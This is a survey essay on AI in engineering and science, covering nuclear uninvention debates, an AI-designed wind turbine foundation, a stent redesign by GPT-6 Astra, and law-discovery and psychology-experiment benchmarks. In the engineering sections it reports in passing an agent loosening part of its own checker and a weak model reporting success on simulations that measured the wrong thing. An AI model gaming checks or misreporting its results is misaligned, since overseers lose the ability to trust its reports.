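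The largest task the experiment left out was producing the fissile material. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants and workshops. By a typical estimate, the plants to make the material would have cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Three person-years of a physicist's time, even at a generous $20,000 a year, would have cost $60,000, a thousandth of the cost of building the plants.

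### Whether people could forget how to build the bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that much of what weapons designers know has never been written down. They reasoned that if the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who later wanted a bomb would still have the physics textbooks but would have to repeat much of the original work.

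Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with designers. In a newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

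These cases show that a description was not enough, but they don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which could account for most of the four years. Dennis offers a case in which material was not the problem. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two weapons tests failed. This evidence is also mixed, because Livermore's designers were trying new ideas, and experienced people might have failed too.

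Dennis agrees that tacit knowledge matters but thinks that lacking it only slows a determined country down. Such a country will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, which gives other governments time to act. He also points out that skill can be built into a machine. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy equipment that does the work.

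Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that their simulation programs did not remove the need for human judgement. According to Dennis, between 10 and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the programs rather than a particular weapon. Like the turbulence models that aircraft designers use, these programs are reliable partly because of experiments that a newcomer has not done.

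The Nth Country Experiment only partly counters MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Dobson and Selden showed that good physicists could recover the explicit knowledge, but MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about everything else a working arsenal needs. They also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is therefore more useful for understanding disarmament than terrorism, and later work has applied it to disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

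### If the bomb had been easy to make

Nobody knew in January 1939 that a bomb would need huge factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could ask colleagues to stop publishing, but few would agree without a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some physicists would work out why. It could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

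Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident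 that it is false.

Fission is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the bomb turned out to be hard to make. It is better evidence of how little discoverers can foresee. In the spring of 1939 Bohr, Fermi and Joliot all thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were picturing a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, and they were right about that kind. A year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, concluded that enough of a rare form of uranium could be separated to make a bomb. Scientists had to do further research to learn how hard the engineering would be.

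Bostrom's urn metaphor is misleading in one respect, because it represents a technology as a single draw, and the atomic bomb took many discoveries. Weart's partial list of them has nine entries, dating from 1934 to 1940. Each gave scientists a chance to notice the danger, and they kept the last four out of print. In Bostrom's imagined world, a single insight is enough to make the bomb possible, so scientists get no such warning.

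### Design skill without material

Suppose that an AI system gave anyone the skill of a good weapons designer but no uranium or plutonium. The Manhattan Project's accounts suggest how little that might save. Free design would have cut the bill by 4%, the share that went to Los Alamos, or by about 8% if the whole research budget counts as design. The saving in time could be nothing at all. When design and production run side by side, the time to a first weapon is roughly

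T = max(T_design, T_material),

so finishing the design early does not help anyone who is still waiting for material.

Recent assessments agree that getting nuclear material is the main obstacle. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, accepts that a non-state group might be able to build a crude device using public information, and therefore treats access to guarded material as the bottleneck. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an industry body for AI companies, agrees, and contrasts nuclear weapons with biology and cyber attacks, where physical barriers give less protection. It expects AI to make existing threats worse, for instance by helping someone plan theft or sabotage, and suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on the knowledge in AI models.

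States are different because some already have material or could make it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that inspectors focus on the production of material because it usually needs large, visible plants, whereas the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. If AI shortened that final stage, which is the hardest for outsiders to see, other governments would have less warning that a country with a stock of material was building a weapon.

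Allison and Herzog also expect AI to help produce material and conceal the work. This is a serious objection to treating design skill and material as separate. Engineers had to design the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford too, and a system that could design a weapon might well help design a plant. A country would still have to build the plant, supply it with uranium and staff it, and inspectors could detect each of those steps.

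To compare the two sides of this contest, Allison and Herzog define an index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to hide a weapons programme and D is the ability to detect one. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. In their model P then rises along an S-shaped curve as commercial AI improves, while D rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. They chose the starting values themselves, and the model illustrates how the lead could disappear without showing that it will. They also cite a more hopeful argument by Montgomery that states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Their answer is that general-purpose AI is already in such wide commercial use that most states will have people who can work with it.

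Repeating the Nth Country Experiment with an AI system in place of the physicists could settle part of this dispute. Livermore could judge its physicists' work because its own staff knew how to design a weapon. AI companies mostly lack that expertise and the necessary security clearances. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's workshops left out weapons development and concentrated on nuclear sites and materials. Their conclusion about the bottleneck is therefore based on the judgement of nuclear security experts, not on a test of what a model can add.

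## An AI-designed foundation for a floating wind turbine

An independent assessment is much easier to get for an offshore platform than for a bomb design. Classification societies publish technical rules for ships and offshore structures, and check designs against them for a fee. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design the foundation of a floating wind turbine, then submitted the design to one of these societies. The agent, called The AI Engineer, uses a large language model to run conventional engineering software.

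The foundation is a semi-submersible, a partly submerged frame of hollow steel columns and braces that floats while mooring lines hold it in place. It has to carry a 20-megawatt (MW) turbine for 25 years without tilting too far, cracking, or swaying in time with the rotor. Engineers know the governing laws and have simulators for each part of the problem, though one run can take hours or days. Yu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is the work between runs, when engineers move data from one program to another and try to find out why a calculation failed.

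### From a written request to a steel structure

The AI Engineer works in four phases. It turns a written request, the sea conditions and the society's rules into a structured specification, optimizes a design, produces drawings and a report, and scores the result.

Optimization starts from a public reference design, such as the OC4 semi-submersible for a 5 MW turbine. The system marks out the space that steel may occupy and divides it into small elements. A method called bi-directional evolutionary structural optimization (BESO) then looks for the stiffest layout that a fixed amount of material allows. It minimises the compliance

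C = ½ UᵀKU,

where U lists how far each point of the structure moves under load and K is the matrix of stiffnesses. A lower C means that the structure gives less. Each element is either solid or nearly empty, with a density of 1 or 0.001. After each structural calculation, BESO removes elements that do little work and puts material back where the strain is high. It stops when C changes by less than 0.1% between rounds.

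The system then enlarges the layout for the bigger turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by the square root of the ratio of the two turbines' power. This factor is √(20/5) = 2 if the system starts from the 5 MW design. A small optimization then adjusts the factor to save steel while keeping the tilt caused by the wind's thrust to 5° or less.

Particle swarm optimization (PSO), a method from 1995, sets the diameter and wall thickness of each tube. It tries many candidates at once and moves each one towards the best dimensions that it and the rest of the swarm have found, for up to 100 rounds. PSO looks for the lightest design that meets several limits. While the turbine is running, the platform may tilt by no more than 5° on average and 10° at any moment. Each tube's unity check, roughly the load on it divided by the load that the rules allow, may not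 exceed 1.0. Fatigue damage over the design life may not exceed a third of the amount that would cause failure. A full simulation of wind, waves, moorings and controls in a program called Zwind is too slow to run on every candidate, so PSO mostly relies on a quicker calculation from a single static solution.

Each phase returns a log, a set of measurements and a flag that signals failure. If the flag is on or any measurement breaks a limit, the system changes the settings and repeats the phase. If the mesh is distorted, it rebuilds the elements around the fault. If a calculation does not converge, it loosens the solver's tolerance or applies the load in smaller steps. When a tube is too weak, the optimizer changes the dimensions, and when the limits can't all be met, the system goes back and redraws the space for the steel. Human engineers loosen tolerances too, but here the system can make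 part of its own checker less strict.

### The automated score

Sending every candidate to a classification society would cost far too much, so the system uses a formula that Yu and colleagues call the Automated Reviewer. It marks each candidate out of 100 on five dimensions, using scales the team fitted to 11 real floating wind projects. Scoring takes two to five minutes and involves no simulation. The search can stop only when the weighted total is at least 85 and no single mark is below 60. The marks in this example are invented.

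| Dimension | Weight | Example mark | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 0.15 | 100 | 15.0 |
| Steel per MW | 0.30 | 95 | 28.5 |
| Cost per kilowatt | 0.25 | 95 | 23.75 |
| Ease of construction | 0.15 | 62 | 9.3 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 85 | 12.75 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 89.3 |

This design would pass. With a construction mark of 58 its total would still be 88.7, but it would fail because of the minimum.

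Capacity, steel and cost make up 70% of the score. A design that scores only 60 on both construction and fatigue could pass by averaging about 96 on the other three. So the score mainly measures whether a design is competitive, and the design's safety depends mostly on the limits in the optimization.

### The results and the approval

The best candidate scored 91. It needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per MW, or about 5,110 tonnes for the whole foundation. TuQiang, a Chinese 20 MW demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years, needs 278 tonnes per MW, or about 5,560 tonnes. The estimated capital cost fell from ¥19,800 to ¥18,197 per kilowatt.

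The savings in steel weight and cost are both 8.1%, and multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the steel weights gives exactly ¥18,197. The team probably calculated the cost that way, in which case the lower cost adds no evidence beyond the lower weight. The estimated cost also looks too low. Over 20 MW, the saving is about ¥32 million, or ¥71,000 for each tonne of steel saved, which is several times the normal cost of fabricated steel.

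The comparison with 200 people and two years is also uneven, because a consortium developing a demonstration unit presumably does much more than settle the concept. The AI system itself took about three person-months to set up. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation both co-wrote the paper, and TuQiang was one of the 11 projects on which the scoring scales were based, so the team knew the design it had to beat.

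The China Classification Society's panel sent three rounds of questions. The first was about the overall concept and its stability, the second about strength and fatigue, and the third about the moorings and extreme conditions. Yu and colleagues answered with more analyses and some revisions to the design, and the society then granted approval in principle. The system's records helped because they let the team trace each number the panel questioned back to its calculation.

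Approval in principle covers only the concept. ABS, an American classification society, explains in *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023) that it comes with a list of conditions the client must meet to get final approval. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* adds that it does not guarantee regulatory approval. Such approvals are fairly common, and Bureau Veritas, a French society, reviews more than 80 a year. The approval is good evidence that an AI agent can produce a concept that experts take seriously, but it falls well short of permission to build.

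Yu and colleagues also claim that the approval proves their threshold of 85 faithfully predicts regulators' judgment, but a single success can't prove that. They submitted only their best design, so nobody knows whether one with a score of 65 would have failed. Many such designs would probably pass. The team set the threshold at the 90th percentile of reference projects that regulators had already approved, so roughly nine in ten of those projects scored lower.

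The team's other evidence is a comparison with a second score, which it based on published classification rules and applied to the same 11 projects. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 11 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be anything from weak to excellent. The team also reports close agreement for 89% of projects, but no whole number of projects out of 11 gives that percentage. It would fit 49 out of 55, if the team counted each of the five dimensions separately. Both scores are the team's own, and neither is a regulator's verdict.

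### How far to trust the simulators

The panel reviewed calculations, so its verdict also depends on the accuracy of the simulators. The *OC6 Phase Ia Definition Document*, from the US national laboratory NREL, reports that design tools under-predicted structural loads by about 20% on average for the OC4 semi-submersible, a floating platform with a different turbine. If a tool predicts only 80% of the real load, the real load is 1.25 times the prediction, and a tube with a calculated unity check of 0.9 is really at about 1.13, which is over the limit.

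More recent models do better, but still make sizeable errors. *Second-order difference-frequency effects on floating wind turbine responses* (Zhang, Tosdevin and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of calculating wave forces against measurements from a 1:70 scale model of a 15 MW floating turbine. In the roughest waves, the best method's estimate of how much the platform moved back and forth was off by up to 18%. Its errors for vertical motion, tilting and mooring tension were smaller.

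The safety factors in the rules are meant to absorb errors like these, and TuQiang's designers had to rely on simulation too. However, an optimizer that removes steel until the checks only just pass also removes any spare strength that a cautious engineer would have left. The design could fail in the way Puckett's triangular wing did, which was better only in a theory that ignored friction. Yu and colleagues accept that breaking waves and slamming forces call for wave-basin tests or simulations that take an enormous amount of computing, and that only a full-size prototype can show whether the design survives a typhoon. Their system can't arrange such tests, and it does not plan welds or lifting operations in the shipyard. People still have to do the detailed design and construction.

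### What the language model added

BESO found the layout and PSO found the dimensions, while the language model read the request, called the programs and responded when something failed. Even its part in handling failures may have been small. Yu and colleagues write that the system matches each kind of failure with a predefined remedy, so that an auditor can reconstruct a decision without knowing what happened inside the model, but a conventional script could apply the same remedies. They also write that random variation in the model's output affects the higher-level decisions, and they recommend running a design campaign several times before submitting anything to a regulator. Running the same tools under a fixed script and comparing the designs would test whether the model made a difference, but they report no such run.

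Language models had also run this kind of software before. In *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a team of AI agents used several of the same programs to analyse more than 400 drone wing configurations without a failed mesh or calculation.

Saving people this work is still valuable. BESO belongs to a family of methods called topology optimization. *TO-Master* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as mature, but says that preparing the geometry, mesh and loads for them still takes substantial manual effort. According to *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign* (2026), a single engineering change can take weeks or months to resolve. A small team with a reliable agent could consider far more designs, even if the agent had no ideas of its own.

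### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

A November 2026 study provides better evidence that a language model can contribute ideas. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent, strain concentrates in 60 bends called crowns. The agent had to reduce that strain without narrowing the opening, using more metal or letting the stent shorten too much.

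The agent could change about 1,650 values and had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. Fifteen simulations are far too few for the usual optimizers. A simplex search, for example, needs one simulation per value plus one just to begin. Tosca, an industrial program, can handle many values by moving every point on the surface slightly after each simulation, but it can't change basic proportions such as strut length.

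The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns, so only six crowns exceeded it. The agent lowered it from 0.1604 to 0.1085, or by 32%, for $19 of language-model use. Tosca lowered it by 10% from the same starting point and then stopped improving. The agent did not use an optimizer to search for designs. It proposed three different concepts in its first round, and the best cut the score by 24%. It later set as many as 1,200 values at once, but gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so 27 to 40 numbers were enough to describe most designs.

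Two controls show where the ideas came from. When Starostina and colleagues removed the physics from the prompt and left only the numbers, the model made a useless change, so its first idea had depended on knowing what a stent is. They also replayed the run from the end of the first round with the results shuffled between crowns. Of the agent's 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained, 14 followed the shuffled numbers, and only one matched a crown that the simulation had found to be among the worst. With the real results, 12 of 18 were right. So the agent was using the results, although this control covered only a few continuations of one run.

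Nobody has made the stent, and the improvement was smaller in a fuller simulation. The optimization used a reduced simulation that left out crimping, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. A colleague tested one of the agent's earlier designs in a fuller model of the same stent, which took up to 39 hours per run. That design had 25% less strain than the original in the reduced simulation, but only 14% less in the fuller one. Its most damaged spot had 63% less damage, but slightly more of the metal passed the damage threshold overall, and crimping took about 16% more force.

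GPT-6 Astra was the only model that worked on the stent, and in only two runs. The original was an openly published research design, which is probably easier to improve than a good commercial one. On a much simpler problem with four values, a conventional Bayesian optimizer performed nearly as well as the language models. People also had to write the simulation set-up and define every value the agent could change. When Starostina and colleagues let language models write the set-up for another problem, the weakest model produced simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing, and then reported success.

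### Whether an AI engineer differs from an AI scientist

Yu and colleagues think systems like theirs belong to a different class from AI agents for scientific discovery. An AI scientist proposes plausible hypotheses that somebody then has to test in a laboratory, and it often stops at an arbitrary point, such as a fixed number of rounds. The AI Engineer immediately checks every proposal with solvers and against written limits, "leaving no room for unverifiable speculation". A design with a unity check of 1.05 fails, however persuasive the text supporting it.

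This is an advantage over an agent that can only criticise its own writing. The stent study also supports this, since the agent's predictions became more accurate as results came in. But a solver only shows how a design behaves in simulation. The claim that the foundation will survive a typhoon is still a prediction about nature, and it needs a physical test just as a hypothesis in biology does. Drawing on a round table of engineers, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that good predictive performance is not enough to justify putting a system into use, and that AI agents still depend on people's objectives, physical models and validation.

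The contrast also doesn't hold for mathematical discovery, where a program can check a proof and no wave-basin test is needed to confirm the result. The benefit Yu and colleagues describe comes from having a fast, strict checker.

### Where the method would work

Yu and colleagues expect their system to transfer to bridges, tall buildings and aircraft parts, provided it has a solver that can evaluate a candidate design, written criteria that it can turn into numerical limits, and a set of existing designs for calibrating the score. They say the system would not currently help in fields that rely on empirical correlations or have no standard route to certification.

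Those conditions exclude a lot of important engineering. Durand and Lesley carved so many propellers because they had no adequate solver for them. Early aircraft had no written criteria for handling until engineers worked out with pilots how hard a stick should be to pull. The builders of the first atomic bombs, like the builders of the first example of anything, had no earlier examples to calibrate against. Even where earlier designs exist, a score based on them may favour similar designs.

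Someone who wants to cause harm could ignore two of the three conditions. Certification protects the public from mistakes by people who want approval, and a person designing a weapon could leave out the Automated Reviewer. The software that coordinates the system is open source, and Yu and colleagues estimate that adapting it to a new field would take about three person-months, as the original did, or less. But the system would still need a good solver for the weapon, and somebody would have to build the weapon.

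The foundation is more likely to cause harm through an accident than through misuse. If the simulator underestimates some load, every copy of the platform in a wind farm will have the same weakness. That danger would develop slowly because a shipyard has to assemble 5,000 tonnes of steel for each platform, and engineers could find the fault during detailed design, at final approval or in a prototype. Yu and colleagues want the human engineer who submits a design to remain accountable if it fails. That engineer would be accountable for a structure that software had designed, partly based on calculations the same software had run.

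## AI systems that look for laws in planetary orbits and human choices

The floating foundation's designers could start from laws that earlier scientists had found. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published one that nobody had known: the square of the time T that a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from the Sun. Measured in years and in multiples of the Earth's distance, both T and a are 1 for the Earth, and so are T² and a³. For Jupiter, T is 11.86 and a is 5.20, which gives

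T² = 11.86² ≈ 140.7 and a³ = 5.20³ ≈ 140.6.

In the late 1970s Pat Langley began writing BACON, a program that could find this law in a table of numbers. Herbert Simon, whose account of design opened this subject, later worked on it with him. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes BACON as using heuristic search to look for simple numerical laws relating two variables, which means that it followed rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. It stopped when the result was constant.

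| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so the program tries the ratio a/T. This ratio falls as a rises, so the program multiplies it by a to get a²/T. Since a/T falls while a²/T rises, the program multiplies those two terms and gets a³/T², which is the same for every planet.

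BACON could find in three steps what took Kepler years, but people had already given it the right two columns of data, and much of the discovery was in choosing what to compare. Astronomers saw only the planets' directions, which shift as the Earth moves. Kepler could turn these into distances from the Sun only by accepting Copernicus's view that the planets circle it. In an Earth-centred astronomy, nobody would have thought of making a column of those distances.

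### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A neural network trained on raw positions has to find its own variables. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such a network could get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. Kepler described the shapes and timings of orbits. Newton derived them from a force between any two masses,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

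where r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

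To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained it to predict the force on a planet from a few examples, which should be enough for a model that already works with masses and distances. For our own solar system, they trained it on 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on the predicted forces. Symbolic regression, a modern relative of BACON, searches for a formula that fits data. Five random samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a very simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

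Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas. If the transformer's predictions are too erratic for any simple law to fit, symbolic regression will return a different meaningless formula each time. The result is therefore better evidence that the transformer learned no law of force than that it learned five different ones.

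Another objection is that an orbit doesn't reveal the planet's mass, which is needed to work out the force, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun. The team partly allowed for this by supplying two true force values for each test system. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. Symbolic regression again returned a nonsensical law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

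Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, and an inverse-square law is hard to find without reliable distances. Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make the network more stable, and varied how many past positions the network received.

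With 100 past positions, the team could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Newton's laws suggest why. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

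and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. A model that sees two positions has little to fit an ellipse to, so the easiest way to predict is to work out the acceleration.

This explains the earlier failure well, but people had again done part of the discovery. The team chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs two. They also gave every sun the same mass. With suns of different masses, as in the original experiment, two positions would not be enough to predict a third. The model with the long window predicted better, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

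### Laws that no model could have memorised

Newton's law appears many times in the training data of every large language model, so researchers now test discovery with laws they have made up. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks in NewtonBench, an earlier test that used altered textbook laws, and about half as many when the data contained a little noise.

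Their own test has 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or a force that periodically reverses. The model places particles, receives noisy data on their tracks, and submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and at least 90% of the marks for its explanation, which another language model grades against an expert's rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. It and GPT-5.5 mostly failed in worlds where something important was hidden.

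GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed in fewer worlds. Wiemann's team take this as a sign that a model can predict better without understanding better, but the average explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, are too close to show that. Runs with different numbers of experiments give better evidence. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, as if it were tuning the numbers in a theory it had already settled on.

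By October 2026, *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) had tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, the model that redesigned the stent. The models tried to recover 20 historical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, each in its original form and in an altered one. With four measurements fixed in advance, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in two thirds of its attempts at the original historical laws, but no model recovered any of the altered ones.

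Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws kept the models from accepting unfamiliar ones. The test may also explain part of the zero result, since four measurements will rarely determine an unknown formula, and a careful physicist might fail too. An exact match is also a strict standard. With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the altered recent relations were within tolerance in 65% of cases. When the model was given a formula containing both versions and only had to choose between them, it was right more than 95% of the time after one measurement. The simulators had no noise, which makes that choice much easier than in a laboratory. Still, the contrast suggests that thinking of a candidate law is harder than testing it, as it was with BACON.

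In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, instead put models in a simulated room with balls, boxes and materials for building tools, and told them only to explore. In one of 14 altered rooms, a force drives the red ball north, but pushing any object switches the force off for ten counts. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned collision test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan, much as Hahn and Strassmann could have dismissed the barium they found.

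GPT-6 Astra found and properly supported the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the team told it that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. Both percentages fit a total of 42 runs, so the difference is only about five runs. Even with the clue it failed in most runs, so noticing something odd was not its only difficulty. It usually stopped after about 40 turns, and raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns did not help. In a room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of all the models' reports because they falsely claimed altered laws or gave unsupported explanations.

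### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, according to *The Free Press Journal* in October 2026. Researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915.

Much of the raw material existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also had an anomaly: Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and it turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law could explain. In general relativity the extra turn per orbit is

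Δφ = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and e a measure of how stretched the ellipse is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43.

A system with a 1911 library could therefore have checked its theory without new observations. But in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Newton's law would also give the right figure for Mercury if gravity varied as the inverse of distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Astronomers could not tell which idea was better from Mercury alone. General relativity also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911, and astronomers needed the eclipse of 1919 to test that.

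The test would be hard to run fairly. Scanned books have wrong dates and modern prefaces, so later knowledge can leak in. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model. Whoever writes the prompts also knows the answer, and just asking about gravity and accelerating lifts would give the model a large hint.

A group at the University of Zurich has trained small language models, called Ranke-4B, each only on text from before a cut-off date, the earliest being 1913. The group built them to study how people of the time thought, not to do physics. If a model that small failed to find general relativity, the failure would be very weak evidence about what a large one could do.

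SciGame applies the same idea on a small scale with its recent relations, which come from papers that appeared after the models' stated training cut-offs. With four measurements, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact formula in 21% of its attempts at the unaltered recent relations. These relations are modest, though, and the model did not have to work out which quantities to relate.

### Two systems that run psychology experiments

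Psychologists have no equivalent of Newton's law for human choices, but many of their theories are short programs, and they can pay people to take part in experiments online. Software can therefore propose a theory and test it on people without a laboratory. In 2026 two groups of researchers described systems that do this.

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog. Participants in the study choose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts and a figure for each expert's reliability. There are three well-known theories of how people make this choice. In Take-the-Best, they follow only the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ. In Tallying, they count each product's favourable ratings. In the weighted additive theory, or WADD, they multiply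 each rating by the expert's reliability and add up the results for each product.

AutoCog starts with two theories and repeats a cycle:

1. A language model designs an experiment in which the two theories predict different choices, and a measure for comparing them.
2. The system recruits participants online and collects their choices.
3. Each theory runs as a program and simulates choices, which the system compares with the real ones. A language model diagnoses why the weaker theory failed.
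4. Another language model rewrites or replaces the weaker theory as a Python program, which has to pass automatic checks before the next cycle.

Jagadish's team first tried AutoCog on simulated participants who followed a known rule. It recovered the standard theories and most of the strange rules the team had added, such as always alternating between the two options. So it was not just repeating theories from its language model's training data.

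With real people AutoCog ran ten experiments on 250 participants, starting from Take-the-Best and WADD. Its best theory gives an expert with reliability v a weight of

v^γ,

where the exponent γ varies from person to person. Suppose that an expert with reliability 0.9 favours product A, while experts with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 favour product B. With γ = 0 every expert counts equally and B wins by two to one, as in Tallying. With γ = 1 the totals are 0.9 and 1.5, as in WADD. With γ = 10 they are about 0.35 and 0.14, so A wins, as in Take-the-Best. One number connects three theories that psychologists had treated as rivals.

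On data from an older study that AutoCog had not used, the mean squared error of AutoCog's theory was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for WADD and nearly 0.08 for the other two. This means its predictions were typically off by 19 percentage points and WADD's by 23, which is a moderate improvement. The theory was not new, because two other groups had already found very similar models with AI tools. AutoCog probably found its version independently, since those groups published after the language model's training cut-off.

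A second run used ratings on a scale instead of yes or no. The chosen theory was that each extra point counts for less the higher the rating already is. For example, if the value of a rating is its square root, a product rated 1 and 4 by two equally reliable experts scores 1 + 2 = 3, while one rated 0 and 5 scores only about 2.24, even though both pairs of ratings total 5. The theory did far better than Take-the-Best and Tallying, but those were easy to beat because they ignore the size of differences in ratings. A rival theory from the same run had the same average error, and the researchers chose between the two after looking at plots.

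A follow-up with new participants is stronger evidence, because the team registered its predictions in advance. On choices built to separate the theories, people's choices matched the new theory more often than WADD, Tallying or Take-the-Best. In comparisons like the one above, they preferred the low-range advantage 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54 to 62%). The team also predicted that raising all the ratings would weaken preferences. Raising them weakened preferences by only 2.9 percentage points (interval −0.3 to 6.1), so the true effect could be zero.

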